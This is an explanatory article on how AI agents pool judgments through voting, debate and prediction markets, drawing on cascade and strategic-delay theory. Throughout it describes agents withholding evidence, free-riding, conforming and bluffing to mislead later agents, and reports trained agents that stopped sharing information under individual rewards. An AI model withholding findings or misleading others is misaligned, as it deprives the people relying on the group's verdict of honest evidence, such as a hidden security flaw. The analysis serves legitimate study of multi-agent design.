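# Strategic delay and withholding when AI agents pool judgments in sequence

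## How AI agents pool judgments and what it means to hold back

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task, often with tools such as a search engine, and return an answer. Developers often ask several agents the same question and combine their answers, hoping the group will be wrong less often than its members. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) lists fact checking, code review and grading other models' output among the uses. Some methods prevent agents from seeing each other's answers until all have answered. Others let an agent read earlier answers first, and it may then gain by waiting, copying, withholding evidence or misleading later agents. This raises the questions of when agents behave this way and whether it makes the group's answer less accurate.

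The example used throughout is three agents, A, B and C, that must judge whether a piece of code is safe to release. The code uses text typed by a customer to look up orders in a database. Only B has noticed that the input filter fails to block one unusual character, which would let an attacker read other people's orders. B's discovery is a private signal, meaning something that one agent knows or has worked out and the others have not yet seen.

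### Four ways of combining answers

The simplest arrangement is an ensemble with a majority vote. Each agent receives only the question, and the answer with the most votes wins. The voters may be different models or repeated samples from one model. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Content Knowledge Identification with Multi-Agent Large Language Models (LLMs)*, set up a panel of this kind to grade teachers' answers to mathematics questions. In the "Closed_Judge" setting, five agents judged each answer without seeing one another's verdicts, and a sixth agent accepted a finding once four of the five agreed. A second setting, "Open_Judge", added the verdicts already given to the next judge's prompt, so later judges could copy earlier ones.

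In a debate with simultaneous rounds, agents first answer alone and then revise. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual procedure. In every round after the first, each agent receives the question and the other agents' responses from the previous round, then writes a new answer. A majority vote on the last round's answers decides the outcome. The protocol is simultaneous because agents commit to their answers in each round without seeing the others' answers from that round. An agent can still hold back to some extent by answering vaguely in round one and more precisely once it has read the others' answers.

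In a sequential debate, agents answer one after another, and each sees the answers given before. *ChatEval* (2023), a system that grades text by debate, offered this format as "one-by-one", alongside a simultaneous format called "simultaneous-talk". *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes how the one-by-one format works: the program adds what earlier speakers have said to the next agent's chat history. The opening speaker therefore answers without seeing any other answer, while the last speaker in the round sees all the others. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of AI debate, which contained 151 distinct designs. Turns were simultaneous in 47.0% of the designs, sequential in 42.4% and mixed in 8.0%. They warn that early speakers can anchor later ones, and add that few studies of sequential debate treat speaking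 order as a variable to test.

In the fourth method, agents take turns revising a single number instead of exchanging arguments. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had three agents trade in a market whose price served as the group's probability forecast. A market scoring rule paid each agent according to how much its revision improved the forecast. An agent saw its own signal, the current price, every past trade and, in some markets, the others' public comments, and then chose to buy, sell or hold. If A, B and C used this method, A might lower the probability that the code is unsafe from 50% to 30%, and B might raise it to 90%. C would have to infer from the jump that B had found something, because the price shows what B believes but not why.

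### What independence is worth

The argument for keeping agents apart goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an odd number of voters are each right with the same probability above one half and err independently. A majority vote is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

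If three agents are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, since any of the three could be the one that is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 78.4%. The same calculation gives 83.7% for five agents and 87.4% for seven.

If C copies A, the two always form a majority and B's vote never matters. The group is then right exactly when A is right, which is 70% of the time. One copier among three removes the whole gain, and in the running example, B's discovery can no longer affect the verdict.

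Even partial copying can make pooled judgments less accurate. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, uses a standard model in which each voter follows an outside opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise relies on its own judgment. If the leader and the voters are each right 70% of the time, and each voter follows the leader half the time, a group of three is right 74.2% of the time and a group of seven only 75.1%. With many more voters, accuracy falls back towards 70%, because whenever the leader is wrong each voter has only a 35% chance of being right, and the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Karge gives a condition under which large groups still become almost certain to be right, which for voters like these requires a copying rate below about 29%. Karge also shows that, when the leader and voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two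 votes equals the square of the copying rate, so a correlation of only 0.25 means that agents are copying half the time.

Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence for whoever reads the result. When three independent agents agree, they are right 92.7% of the time. If B and C have both copied A, a unanimous vote is right only 70% of the time, yet the tally looks the same. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that narrow votes carry information too. With fourteen independent advisers of 70% accuracy, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. When an agent hides its dissent, the user therefore loses a warning, even if the agent's vote would not have changed the outcome.

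Real AI agents' errors are correlated even before any agent reads another's answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors. By a standard formula, n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ at 0.39, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) traces a similar failure to shared misconceptions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of fifteen models scored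 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Voting sometimes helps a little. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model scored 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% alone and 87.7% by vote. If their errors had been independent, voting would have given about 94%. These results mean that a group's shortfall from Condorcet's figures is no evidence of copying. A fair test of holding back compares the group with the same agents answering the same questions separately.

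Agents that judge independently can't correct each other's mistakes. In a closed vote on the code, B says "unsafe", A and C say "safe", and the group releases the flawed code. If B had been able to explain its finding first, A and C could have checked it and changed their minds. Designers accept the risk that agents will copy each other in order to allow such exchanges, which help only if agents disclose what they have found.

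### Kinds of holding back

Agents can fail to disclose in several ways, and researchers do not always distinguish them. Strategic delay means putting off a commitment to learn from others or to keep them from learning. B delays strategically if it can choose when to post and waits until A and C have given their verdicts. Withholding means that an agent takes its turn without disclosing evidence or disagreement it has. B withholds if, when called on, it says the code is tidy but does not mention the character that slips past the filter.

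Free-riding is relying on others' answers instead of doing one's own work. If C returns A's verdict without reading the code, C has no private signal to conceal, but the group loses the inspection C would have done. Bluffing is reporting against one's own information to mislead later agents and profit from their error. In the shared forecast, B could push the probability of "unsafe" down, let C push it down further, and then collect the reward for correcting it on a later turn. This works only if B has a second turn or some other way to profit from C's mistake.

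Conformity is adopting the majority's answer, whether or not doing so brings any benefit. Suppose C finds the flaw on its own but votes "safe" after reading two "safe" verdicts. C may have reasoned that two careful reviewers probably outweigh one, which can be perfectly rational. Economists call a run of such choices an information cascade. Or C may simply have yielded, without weighing the evidence or gaining anything. The transcript can look the same in both cases, and much the same if C was free-riding. To tell whether an agent is holding back for some gain or simply yielding, an experimenter has to change the payoff, or what the agent can see, and check whether its behavior changes.

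### Who controls the clock

Most AI agents cannot choose when to act, whereas theories of delay usually assume that people can. A controlling program, or harness, calls the model, supplies the text it reads and carries out its actions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this formally, with the harness mapping the raw situation to a prompt and fixing the set of actions open to the model. Between calls the model does nothing. Galanis's program, for instance, rebuilt the whole prompt for every turn, including the trading history, because the models keep no memory of their own. The three traders always acted in the same order.

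An agent in such a system cannot postpone its turn, but it can reveal little when it acts. This can delay the agent's information if it will get another turn, but otherwise withholds it permanently. In a three-round market, each of Galanis's traders acted once, so a trader that chose "hold" never revealed its signal. In a nine-round market, each trader had two more turns, so an early "hold" could serve as a delay.

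A few recent systems let agents wait. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and gave every agent a tool for waiting until messages arrive, since some jobs depend on others being finished. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) dropped turn order. Their agents work at the same time and decide when to send and read messages, so an agent can read all the messages available to it before contributing.

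### Where an incentive could come from

Jha and colleagues also ran the clearest test of how the reward affects disclosure. Each of four agents received one private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four in ascending order. Agents trained on a shared team reward succeeded 93% of the time, while agents rewarded only for their own correct list succeeded 13% of the time. As training went on, more of the second group read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending theirs. Sending a number helps only the agents that receive it, so each of these agents did best by letting the others share first.

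Rewarding agents for being individually right does not always have this effect. On a second task, searching a maze of rooms, the two kinds of reward produced about equal success, because any agent could find the exit by itself and teammates' reports helped it do so. The models were small and each condition had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 80 points is hard to attribute to chance.

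A team reward removes the motive to hide evidence but can leave a motive to idle. Zarov and colleagues gave every agent in a team the same credit for the outcome without estimating individual contributions, so training would reinforce an idle member of a winning team as much as a busy one. Their teams still improved with training. But *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports "lazy agents" in jointly trained teams and traces them to the loss function used in training. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines a weighted team reward with a reward for each agent's own role. For a pair of agents that write and test code, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the finished program passes.

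Agents have more reason to withhold a signal when they earn by outdoing one another, because disclosing it helps a rival. Galanis found that a trader's profit rose with its own capability and fell as the average capability of its group rose. A prompt can also give an agent a goal. Galanis told some traders to maximise their payoff in the current round and others to maximise it over all their rounds. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, told some of their traders to bet against the truth.

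Habits left by training do not depend on a payoff. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that debating agents can settle on a wrong consensus under social pressure. Begin and colleagues found that training can make agents err alike even without contact between them. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that evaluators ranked higher, raised the correlation between the errors of copies of one model from 0.56 to 0.80. Agents trained this way will often agree whether or not any of them has copied another.

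When agents report probabilities, designers can try to reward honesty directly with a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster the most in expectation when it reports its true belief. Suppose the payment falls by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the code is unsafe, 0 if it is safe). An agent that believes "unsafe" is 70% likely then expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70%, and more by reporting anything else. This guarantee holds for an agent that cares only about the score on its current report. An agent that will report again, or that profits when others are wrong, also has to consider what others will learn from its report.

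## Theory of waiting and copying

Agents that want only to be right, and gain nothing from each other's mistakes, can still keep a group from learning what they know. Two 1992 economics papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, explained how. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed. In the early models agents answer in a fixed order, and later models let them choose when to answer.

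### Copying in a fixed order

In the simplest model, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Agents answer one after another. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the signals err independently. Each agent sees the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

Suppose for now that A, B and C have only hunches about the code. A goes first and reports its signal. If B's signal agrees with A's answer, B repeats that answer. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and B follows its own. Either way, B's answer reveals B's signal.

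C is the first agent that might copy. If A and B have both said "safe" and C's signal points to "unsafe", C has two signals against one, so "safe" is still 70% likely and C says "safe". C would also have said "safe" if its signal had pointed to "safe", so later agents learn nothing from its answer. The next agent faces the same choice and also copies. If A and B disagree, their signals cancel out and C answers as if it were first.

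Copying therefore starts once one answer leads by two. In each successive pair of signals, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next pair starts from a tie. The herd is wrong with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, and right about 84.5% of the time. On average, about 3.4 agents reveal their signals before copying begins, however many agents follow.

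The same arithmetic gives the accuracy of a majority vote for groups of different sizes:

| Number of agents | Simultaneous vote | Sequential vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 84.4% |

Three agents lose no accuracy by answering in sequence, because C copies only when A and B have already decided the vote. But copying hides any disagreement from C that would have warned of a possible error, so a unanimous verdict is right only 84.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% when all three agents answer independently. In larger groups, answering in sequence also makes the vote less accurate, and no sequence, however long, does much better than five independent voters.

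The order in which agents answer can also change the group's answer. Suppose two of five agents have a "safe" signal and three have an "unsafe" one. All five say "safe" if the two with "safe" signals go first, but "unsafe" if two with "unsafe" signals do. A simultaneous vote gives "unsafe" by three to two.

These figures depend on how agents break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a formula for agents that toss a coin when their evidence is balanced. If signals are 70% accurate, the herd is then right only 75.3% of the time. B's answer is also less informative, since it may reflect a coin toss. The survey adds that a second agent slightly overconfident in its own signal improves everyone else's decisions, because it always reports that signal.

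A first speaker who is slightly more accurate than the others can make the group less accurate. If A is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, B defers to A, and so does every agent after B, so the whole group is right 71% of the time. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which limits this kind of deference.

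### What stops a herd

An agent should overrule two earlier verdicts if its own evidence is right more than 84.5% of the time. In the running example, B has found a character that gets past the filter and can check that it does, so B should say "unsafe" even after hearing "safe" twice. If B says "safe" anyway, it is either yielding to the majority or holding back for some other gain. This is not an information cascade, because a rational agent with B's evidence would not copy the earlier verdicts.

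Later agents would also give B's dissent extra weight. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Callander and Hörner in which some agents know much more than others. An agent that contradicts several predecessors is probably one of the well-informed ones, so following the minority can be rational.

With two possible states of the world and a finite set of answers, a long sequence of agents is sure to settle on the truth only if signals can be arbitrarily strong. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more states, the same signals and payoffs can lead agents to the truth from some starting beliefs and to a wrong herd from others. In one of the paper's examples, adding a third option to the agents' original two removes the risk of a wrong herd.

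Herds are also easy to disrupt. Suppose two agents have given "safe" verdicts, and someone then publishes a test result that points to "unsafe" and is as reliable as one agent's signal. The test result cancels one of the two verdicts, and the next agent goes back to using its own signal.

Whether a cascade forms also depends on how agents can answer. If they report exact probabilities and lose more the further they are from the truth, each report reveals the signal behind it, and no cascade forms. A few coarse options may be worse than two. Suppose agents can answer 0, ½ or 1 and lose the squared distance from the truth. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the first agent expects to lose 0.30 by following its signal and 0.25 by choosing ½, so it picks ½ regardless of its signal, and every later agent does the same. With five evenly spaced options, the survey's measure of typical error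 falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

A continuous range of answers doesn't prevent copying if a near miss earns nothing. In Banerjee's model, agents look for one winning point on a line. Some have no signal, and the rest can't tell whether their signal is exactly right or worthless. An earlier agent's choice might be the winning point, while a point just beside it almost certainly isn't, so agents copy the choice exactly and may all settle on a wrong point. Searching a program for the one faulty line is a similar problem.

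### Choosing when to answer

Now suppose each agent can answer or wait at every step, and answers are final. Waiting is worthwhile only if what the agent sees in the meantime might change its answer. Waiting also has a downside, such as a prize that shrinks over time.

Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and both know these figures. The stronger agent gains nothing by waiting, because a 60% signal can never outweigh its own. The weaker agent can raise its accuracy from 60% to 80% by waiting and copying, and it will do so as long as the prize loses less than a quarter of its value while it waits. Both are then right 80% of the time, which is the best anyone could do with these two signals. The option to wait therefore helps the group in this example. If the agents answered at the same time, they would disagree 44% of the time, and settling disagreements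 by coin toss would make the pair right only 70% of the time.

In a larger group, the same behavior can be harmful. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and four others are right 70% of the time. If the most accurate agent answers first and the others copy it, the group is right 80% of the time. If all five had voted separately, the majority would have been right 86.3% of the time. When agents know only their own accuracy, they can also learn from how long others stay silent. In a model by Zhang that the survey describes, less accurate agents are willing to wait longer, so the most accurate agent acts first and the rest follow immediately.

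When agents are equally accurate, it is not obvious which should go first. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) analyses a game in which players can invest in a project or wait, and one player's investment does not affect another's return. *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2012) uses a related two-person game that is small enough to solve by hand. The project returns 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and costs 6.5. Each person's signal is right 70% of the time, and profits shrink by 10% with each round of waiting.

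A person with a favourable signal who invests at once expects a profit of 0.7 × 10 − 6.5 = 0.5. The other person's signal is also favourable 58% of the time, and in that case they invest with probability λ. If the first person waits and sees the other invest, the chance of success rises to 84.5% and the expected profit to about 1.95. The value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 0.58 × λ × 1.95, or about 1.02λ.

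If λ were 1, both would wait, because waiting would be worth twice as much as investing. Both would invest if λ were 0, because nobody would learn anything by waiting. Waiting and investing are equally good when λ is about 0.49, so in equilibrium people with favourable signals hold back about half the time.

Since waiting is then worth as much as investing at once, both people do only as well as if they could not see each other. Ohio State University's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, lecture notes on Chamley and Gale's paper, derives the same result for their model, showing that delay cancels the whole gain from watching others. Imposing an order would do better in the two-person game. With favourable signals, the first person would still expect 0.5 and the second would expect 1.02.

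Chamley and Gale found that, beyond some point, adding players only increases the number who delay. They also found that when rounds are very short, the game ends quickly and a kind of herding causes investment to collapse.

*Social Learning with Endogenous Timing* (Hauser, Murto and Välimäki, 2023) analyzes a game in which players can choose one of two answers or wait, and finds two equilibria. In one, everybody copies the first player to answer, so decisions are quick but often wrong. In the other, players answer gradually and a very large group almost certainly learns the truth, possibly after long delays. The second equilibrium is more accurate than a herd that forms when players answer in a fixed order, but the rules don't ensure that players reach it.

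Murto and Välimäki (2013), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, had reached a similar result for the timing of investments. Players' beliefs converge on the truth, but too late for them to make full use of it. They do better than they would if they couldn't watch each other, but worse than if they had all the information from the start.

### When thinking has a cost

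So far, every agent has received its signal without effort. Now suppose an agent has to work to get one. B has seen A's answer, which is right 70% of the time. B could also inspect the code, and its own inspection would be equally accurate.

If B inspects the code, its signal agrees with A's answer 58% of the time, and that answer is then right with probability 84.5%. The signal disagrees the other 42% of the time, and either answer is then equally likely to be right. B's overall accuracy is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as if it had copied A, so copying is the better choice if inspection takes even a little effort. C can work out that B has copied, faces the same calculation and copies too.

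This is free-riding by a fully rational agent. The group depends on A alone, so it loses the 8.4 percentage points of accuracy that two more independent inspections would have added. The loss grows with the size of the group because every later agent also copies. An agent that could inspect the code with 80% accuracy would gain ten percentage points by inspecting it, and would do so if it valued that gain more than the effort saved by copying.

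Rewarding B and C for the group's accuracy helps only partly. If both do the work, the group recovers those 8.4 points. But if C will copy A regardless, B's vote cannot change the majority, so B has no reason to work either. Both working and both copying are therefore stable outcomes, as long as the effort of working matters less to each agent than 8.4 points of accuracy.

Bikhchandani and colleagues report a similar conclusion from several richer models. Even with very strong signals or a continuous range of answers, a group does not fully learn the truth if every agent's cost of gathering information stays above some minimum, however small.

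### When the option to delay improves coordination

Delay can be more useful when agents need to act together. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents deciding whether to join a task of unknown difficulty. Each agent has a noisy estimate of the difficulty. The payoff for joining is the share of agents that join minus the difficulty, so joining a hard task with few others gives a negative payoff. Agents can join immediately, or wait to see how many others have joined and then decide, but any payoff from joining later is smaller.

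In a very large group, agents who wait can infer the difficulty exactly from the share that joins at once. They then join if the task is feasible and stay out if it isn't. Park and colleagues proved that the option to delay raises total welfare when either late payoffs are small enough or initial estimates are accurate enough. When late payoffs are small, most agents don't wait, but those who do still use what they learn. In other cases, too many agents wait and welfare falls.

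The result assumes that, once the difficulty is known, the remaining agents settle on the outcome that is best for all of them. It also concerns tasks that are more likely to succeed when another agent joins. A vote on the code is a different kind of problem because an additional "safe" vote does not make the code safer.

### Laboratory tests with people

In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2000) tested these ideas with 54 people in groups of nine. Each person drew two balls from one of two urns and had to guess which urn it was. Two balls of the same colour made one urn 80% likely, and a mixed pair gave no information. A correct guess in the first one-minute period earned £3.50, and the prize fell by 25 pence with each further period. Participants could see others' earlier guesses on a board.

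According to the theory, people with two matching balls should guess at once, because waiting would cost them 20 pence on average and gain them half a penny. People with a mixed pair should wait one period, because waiting would cost them 12.5 pence and gain them 38.5 pence. The participants made 90% of their decisions in the predicted period and 9% one period later. Herds formed in almost every game, and a few of the herds were wrong.

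In two further sessions, Sgroi told participants the correct answer after each game. After a wrong herd, their average delay beyond the optimum rose from 0.06 periods to 0.44 in one session and 0.39 in the other. Groups that had herded wrongly but were not told the answer did not slow down. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that people who learn that the majority misled them may wait longer next time instead of relying more on themselves.

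Sgroi's participants had easy choices because one option was always much better than the other. Ivanov and colleagues made the options closer in value and had groups of two and ten play the investment game. People can learn more by waiting in a larger group, so they should hold back more. When the project cost 6.5, theory predicted that people with favourable signals would invest at once 49% of the time in pairs and 7% of the time in groups of ten. The actual figures were 38% and 39%. When it cost 3.5, theory predicted 100% in pairs and 75% in groups of ten, and the actual figures were 78% and 79%.

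The participants delayed less strategically than the theory predicts, and they were also slower to copy others. In groups of ten with the higher cost, people with favourable signals who had waited typically needed to see five or six others invest before investing themselves. Given how the others were actually behaving, one or two would have been enough.

Other experiments found the same broad pattern. In *Strategic Delay and Rational Imitation in the Laboratory*, Ziegelmeyer, Boun My and colleagues (2005) gave each of two people a whole number from −4 to 4 and asked whether the sum was positive or negative. In equilibrium, people with 4 or −4 answer in the first round, those with 3 or −3 in the second, and so on. Better-informed people did answer earlier, but those with 3 or −3 commonly answered in the first round too. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues interpret such departures from equilibrium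 as attempts to take account of the information a decision gives the other person.

*An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing* (2012) likewise found that people delayed in order to learn, especially when their own information gave little support to the risky option. Andreas Park and Sgroi (2011) found stronger herding in an experiment where traders chose when to trade than in comparable experiments where they could not. Traders with extreme information tended to trade first, and those whose information made them likely to herd waited longest. These experiments support the prediction that well-informed people go first, but people seem to judge the value of waiting only roughly.

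### Which assumptions fail for AI agents

In the models, signals err independently, but the errors of Kohli's nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. If two agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are that correlated, an answer they agree on is right 76.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% if their errors were independent. A herd that starts from their agreement is therefore less reliable than the models imply.

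Copying also lowers accuracy less when votes are correlated. In the beta-binomial model, a common way of representing correlated votes, three such agents voting separately would be right about 72% of the time. One copier would lower the group's accuracy by about two percentage points, compared with eight if the votes were independent.

The models also assume that agents know their own and each other's accuracy. Without that knowledge, they can answer in the wrong order. If both agents believe the 60% agent is the more accurate one, it answers first, the 80% agent copies it, and both are right only 60% of the time. Agents can also mistake copies for independent evidence. If three agents answer "safe" but the third copied, an agent that counts all three answers as separate signals would put the probability of "safe" at 92.7% instead of 84.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which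 this error makes groups increasingly confident in a wrong answer.

In the basic models, agents see only each other's answers, but AI agents in a debate usually see reasons too. If every agent could see all earlier signals, a large group would almost certainly find the truth. The cascade model therefore describes panels that pass on only verdicts, like the open panel of Yang and colleagues, better than it describes debates with full arguments. Experiments that compare simultaneous and sequential protocols can test whether AI agents form cascades in practice.

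Partial disclosure may not be enough to stop wrong cascades. The survey describes a model in which they can last forever even though every agent sees its immediate predecessor's signal and all earlier answers. The same is true if agents can ask a predecessor for its reasons but asking slightly lowers their utility, because at some point they do better by copying the answer.

Agents that share everything honestly can still block information by answering too early. *Communication Learning in Social Networks* (Fan, Tong and Zeng, 2012) models agents that must pass on all their signals truthfully but can choose when to answer. In one example, an agent's signal can reach a distant member of the network only through an intermediary. If the intermediary answers immediately, it stops collecting information, and the signal never reaches the distant member.

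## Theory of silence and bluffing when forecasts are scored

In most of the models so far, an agent gains nothing when another agent is wrong. Under a market scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast lets the next agent earn more by correcting it, so an agent that will have another turn may gain by staying silent at first or by misleading the others. Whether it gains depends mainly on how the agents' private signals are related.

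### How the rule pays

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analyses the logarithmic market scoring rule, a popular version that builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson. An agent that moves the forecast from r to q receives log₂(q/r) if the event happens and log₂((1 − q)/(1 − r)) if it does not. A negative amount is a loss. Payments are measured in bits, so moving a forecast from 50% to 100% earns one bit if the event happens.

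In the earlier example, A lowered the forecast that the code is unsafe from 50% to 30%, and B raised it to 90%. If the code is unsafe, A loses 0.74 bits and B gains 1.58. If it is safe, A gains 0.49 bits and B loses 2.81. In both cases, the two scores add up to what a single agent would have scored for moving the forecast from 50% to 90%.

A sponsor covers the agents' total reward, which cannot exceed one bit when the forecast starts at 50%. Without this subsidy, one agent could gain only what another lost, so rational agents would refuse to trade. They would take any offer as a sign that the other side knew something.

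An agent with only one turn does best by reporting what it believes. B cannot change the 30% forecast that A left, so B only has to choose the report with the highest expected score. If B believes that "unsafe" is 90% likely, reporting 90% earns 1.15 bits on average, compared with 0.98 for reporting 70% and 0.94 for reporting 99%. In general, an agent with belief p chooses its report q to maximise p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and the maximum is at q = p.

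An agent with two turns also has to consider where the others will move the forecast before its second turn. It can stay silent on its first turn by leaving the forecast unchanged, which does not lower its score.

### Two examples with Alice and Bob

In the smallest market where this matters, Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. Both know the odds behind each signal, but neither has seen the other's. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that solving this game was often the key step towards results for any number of agents.

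Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove that an agent's expected payment for an honest report equals the amount by which the report reduces uncertainty about the event. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 0.81 bits for an event with a 25% chance, and zero when the answer is certain.

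In the two-bit example, Alice and Bob each hold a fair, independent bit, and the event happens only if both bits are 1. The forecast starts at 25%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If Alice reports honestly, she moves it to 50% when her bit is 1 and to zero when her bit is 0, so 0.50 bits of uncertainty remain on average. Her expected score is the difference, 0.31 bits. Bob's report removes the remaining uncertainty, so his expected score is 0.50 bits.

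Now suppose Alice leaves the forecast at 25% and Bob infers nothing from her silence. Bob moves the forecast to 50% if his bit is 1 and to zero if it is 0, earning 0.31 bits on average. When his bit is 1, which happens half the time, Alice then moves the forecast from 50% to either 100% or zero and earns one bit. When his bit is 0, the forecast is already correct and she earns nothing. She averages 0.50 bits, which is more than she earns by reporting honestly.

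In the two-readings example, the event has a 50% chance, and Alice and Bob each have a reading of it that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If Alice reports first, she moves the forecast to 80% or 20%. This lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so she earns 0.28 bits.

If Alice waits, Bob earns the 0.28 bits instead. Her reading agrees with his 68% of the time, and in those cases she moves the forecast from 80% to 94%, or from 20% to 6%. The other 32% of the time, the two readings cancel out and she moves it back to 50%. The average uncertainty falls from 0.72 bits to 0.54, so waiting earns her only 0.18 bits.

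| Expected payment in bits | Two bits: Alice | Two bits: Bob | Two readings: Alice | Two readings: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice honest on her first turn | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Alice silent on her first turn | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The two bits are informational complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who already knows the other. Alice's bit is worth 0.31 when she uses it alone and 0.50 after Bob has revealed his. The two readings are instead informational substitutes, meaning each is worth less to someone who already knows the other. Alice loses by letting Bob go first because his reading reveals to the market part of the information in hers.

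### When bluffing pays

Alice could also try to mislead Bob. In the two-bit example, suppose her bit is 0 but she moves the forecast to 50%, as if it were 1. If Bob believes her and holds a 1, he moves the forecast to 100%. Alice then moves it to zero and earns an unlimited payment under the formula, because Bob's forecast gave the true outcome zero probability. Complete honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, since Alice would bluff if Bob trusted her completely.

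Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a version of this game in which Alice's first report must be either honest or what she would report if she held a 1. With fair bits, Alice bluffs one-third of the time when she holds a 0. Bob allows for this, so if he holds a 1 and sees a forecast of 50%, he raises it to 75% instead of 100%. Alice scores 0.42 bits on average, more than the 0.31 from honesty but less than the 0.50 from silence, which this version rules out.

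Anunrojwong and colleagues show that Alice's first report in any equilibrium partially discloses her information. Bob interprets the report correctly given how often she bluffs, so he is not systematically fooled. But bluffing makes her report less informative, which makes the forecast after Bob's turn less accurate.

In the two-readings example, a bluff lowers Alice's expected score even if Bob fully believes it. Suppose her reading points to "yes" and she reports 20% instead of 80%. She expects to lose 0.92 bits on that report and regain 0.81 by correcting Bob's forecast afterwards, for a net loss of 0.11 bits. With an honest first report, she would expect to gain 0.28 bits.

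### What determines the equilibrium

Chen and colleagues prove general results for two kinds of signals. Signals are conditionally independent if someone who knows the answer can learn nothing about one agent's signal from another's. The two readings meet this condition because they differ only in their errors. Another example, from Chen and colleagues, is customers who each observe whether a product breaks, where the quality of the batch determines how often products break. If signals are conditionally independent and forecasts are scored by the logarithmic rule, it is an equilibrium for agents to report honestly at the first opportunity. This is the only equilibrium if every possible signal changes an agent's belief and no two signals lead to the same belief.

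In the proof, Alice and Bob's total expected payment is fixed because Bob reports honestly on his only turn and Alice completes the forecast on her last. Alice therefore does best by minimising what Bob earns. When their signals are conditionally independent, Bob's expected payment is the uncertainty about his signal after Alice's report, minus a fixed amount. The more Alice reveals, the easier his signal is to predict and the less he earns.

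In the two-readings example, Bob's reading is initially a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. Once Alice reports honestly, his reading has a 68% chance of matching hers, and its entropy falls to 0.90 bits. The fixed amount to subtract is 0.72 bits, the entropy that remains for someone who knows the answer. Alice's honesty therefore cuts Bob's expected payment from 0.28 to 0.18, and she gains the difference.

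Signals are unconditionally independent if one agent's signal does not help predict another's before the answer is known. One possible example is votes in an election, where the result depends on all of them. Alice's disclosure then cannot make Bob's signal more predictable, but he can learn from it what his signal implies. In the two-bit example, if Bob holds a 1, he knows the answer as soon as he learns Alice's bit. Any disclosure by Alice therefore tends to raise Bob's payment and lower hers.

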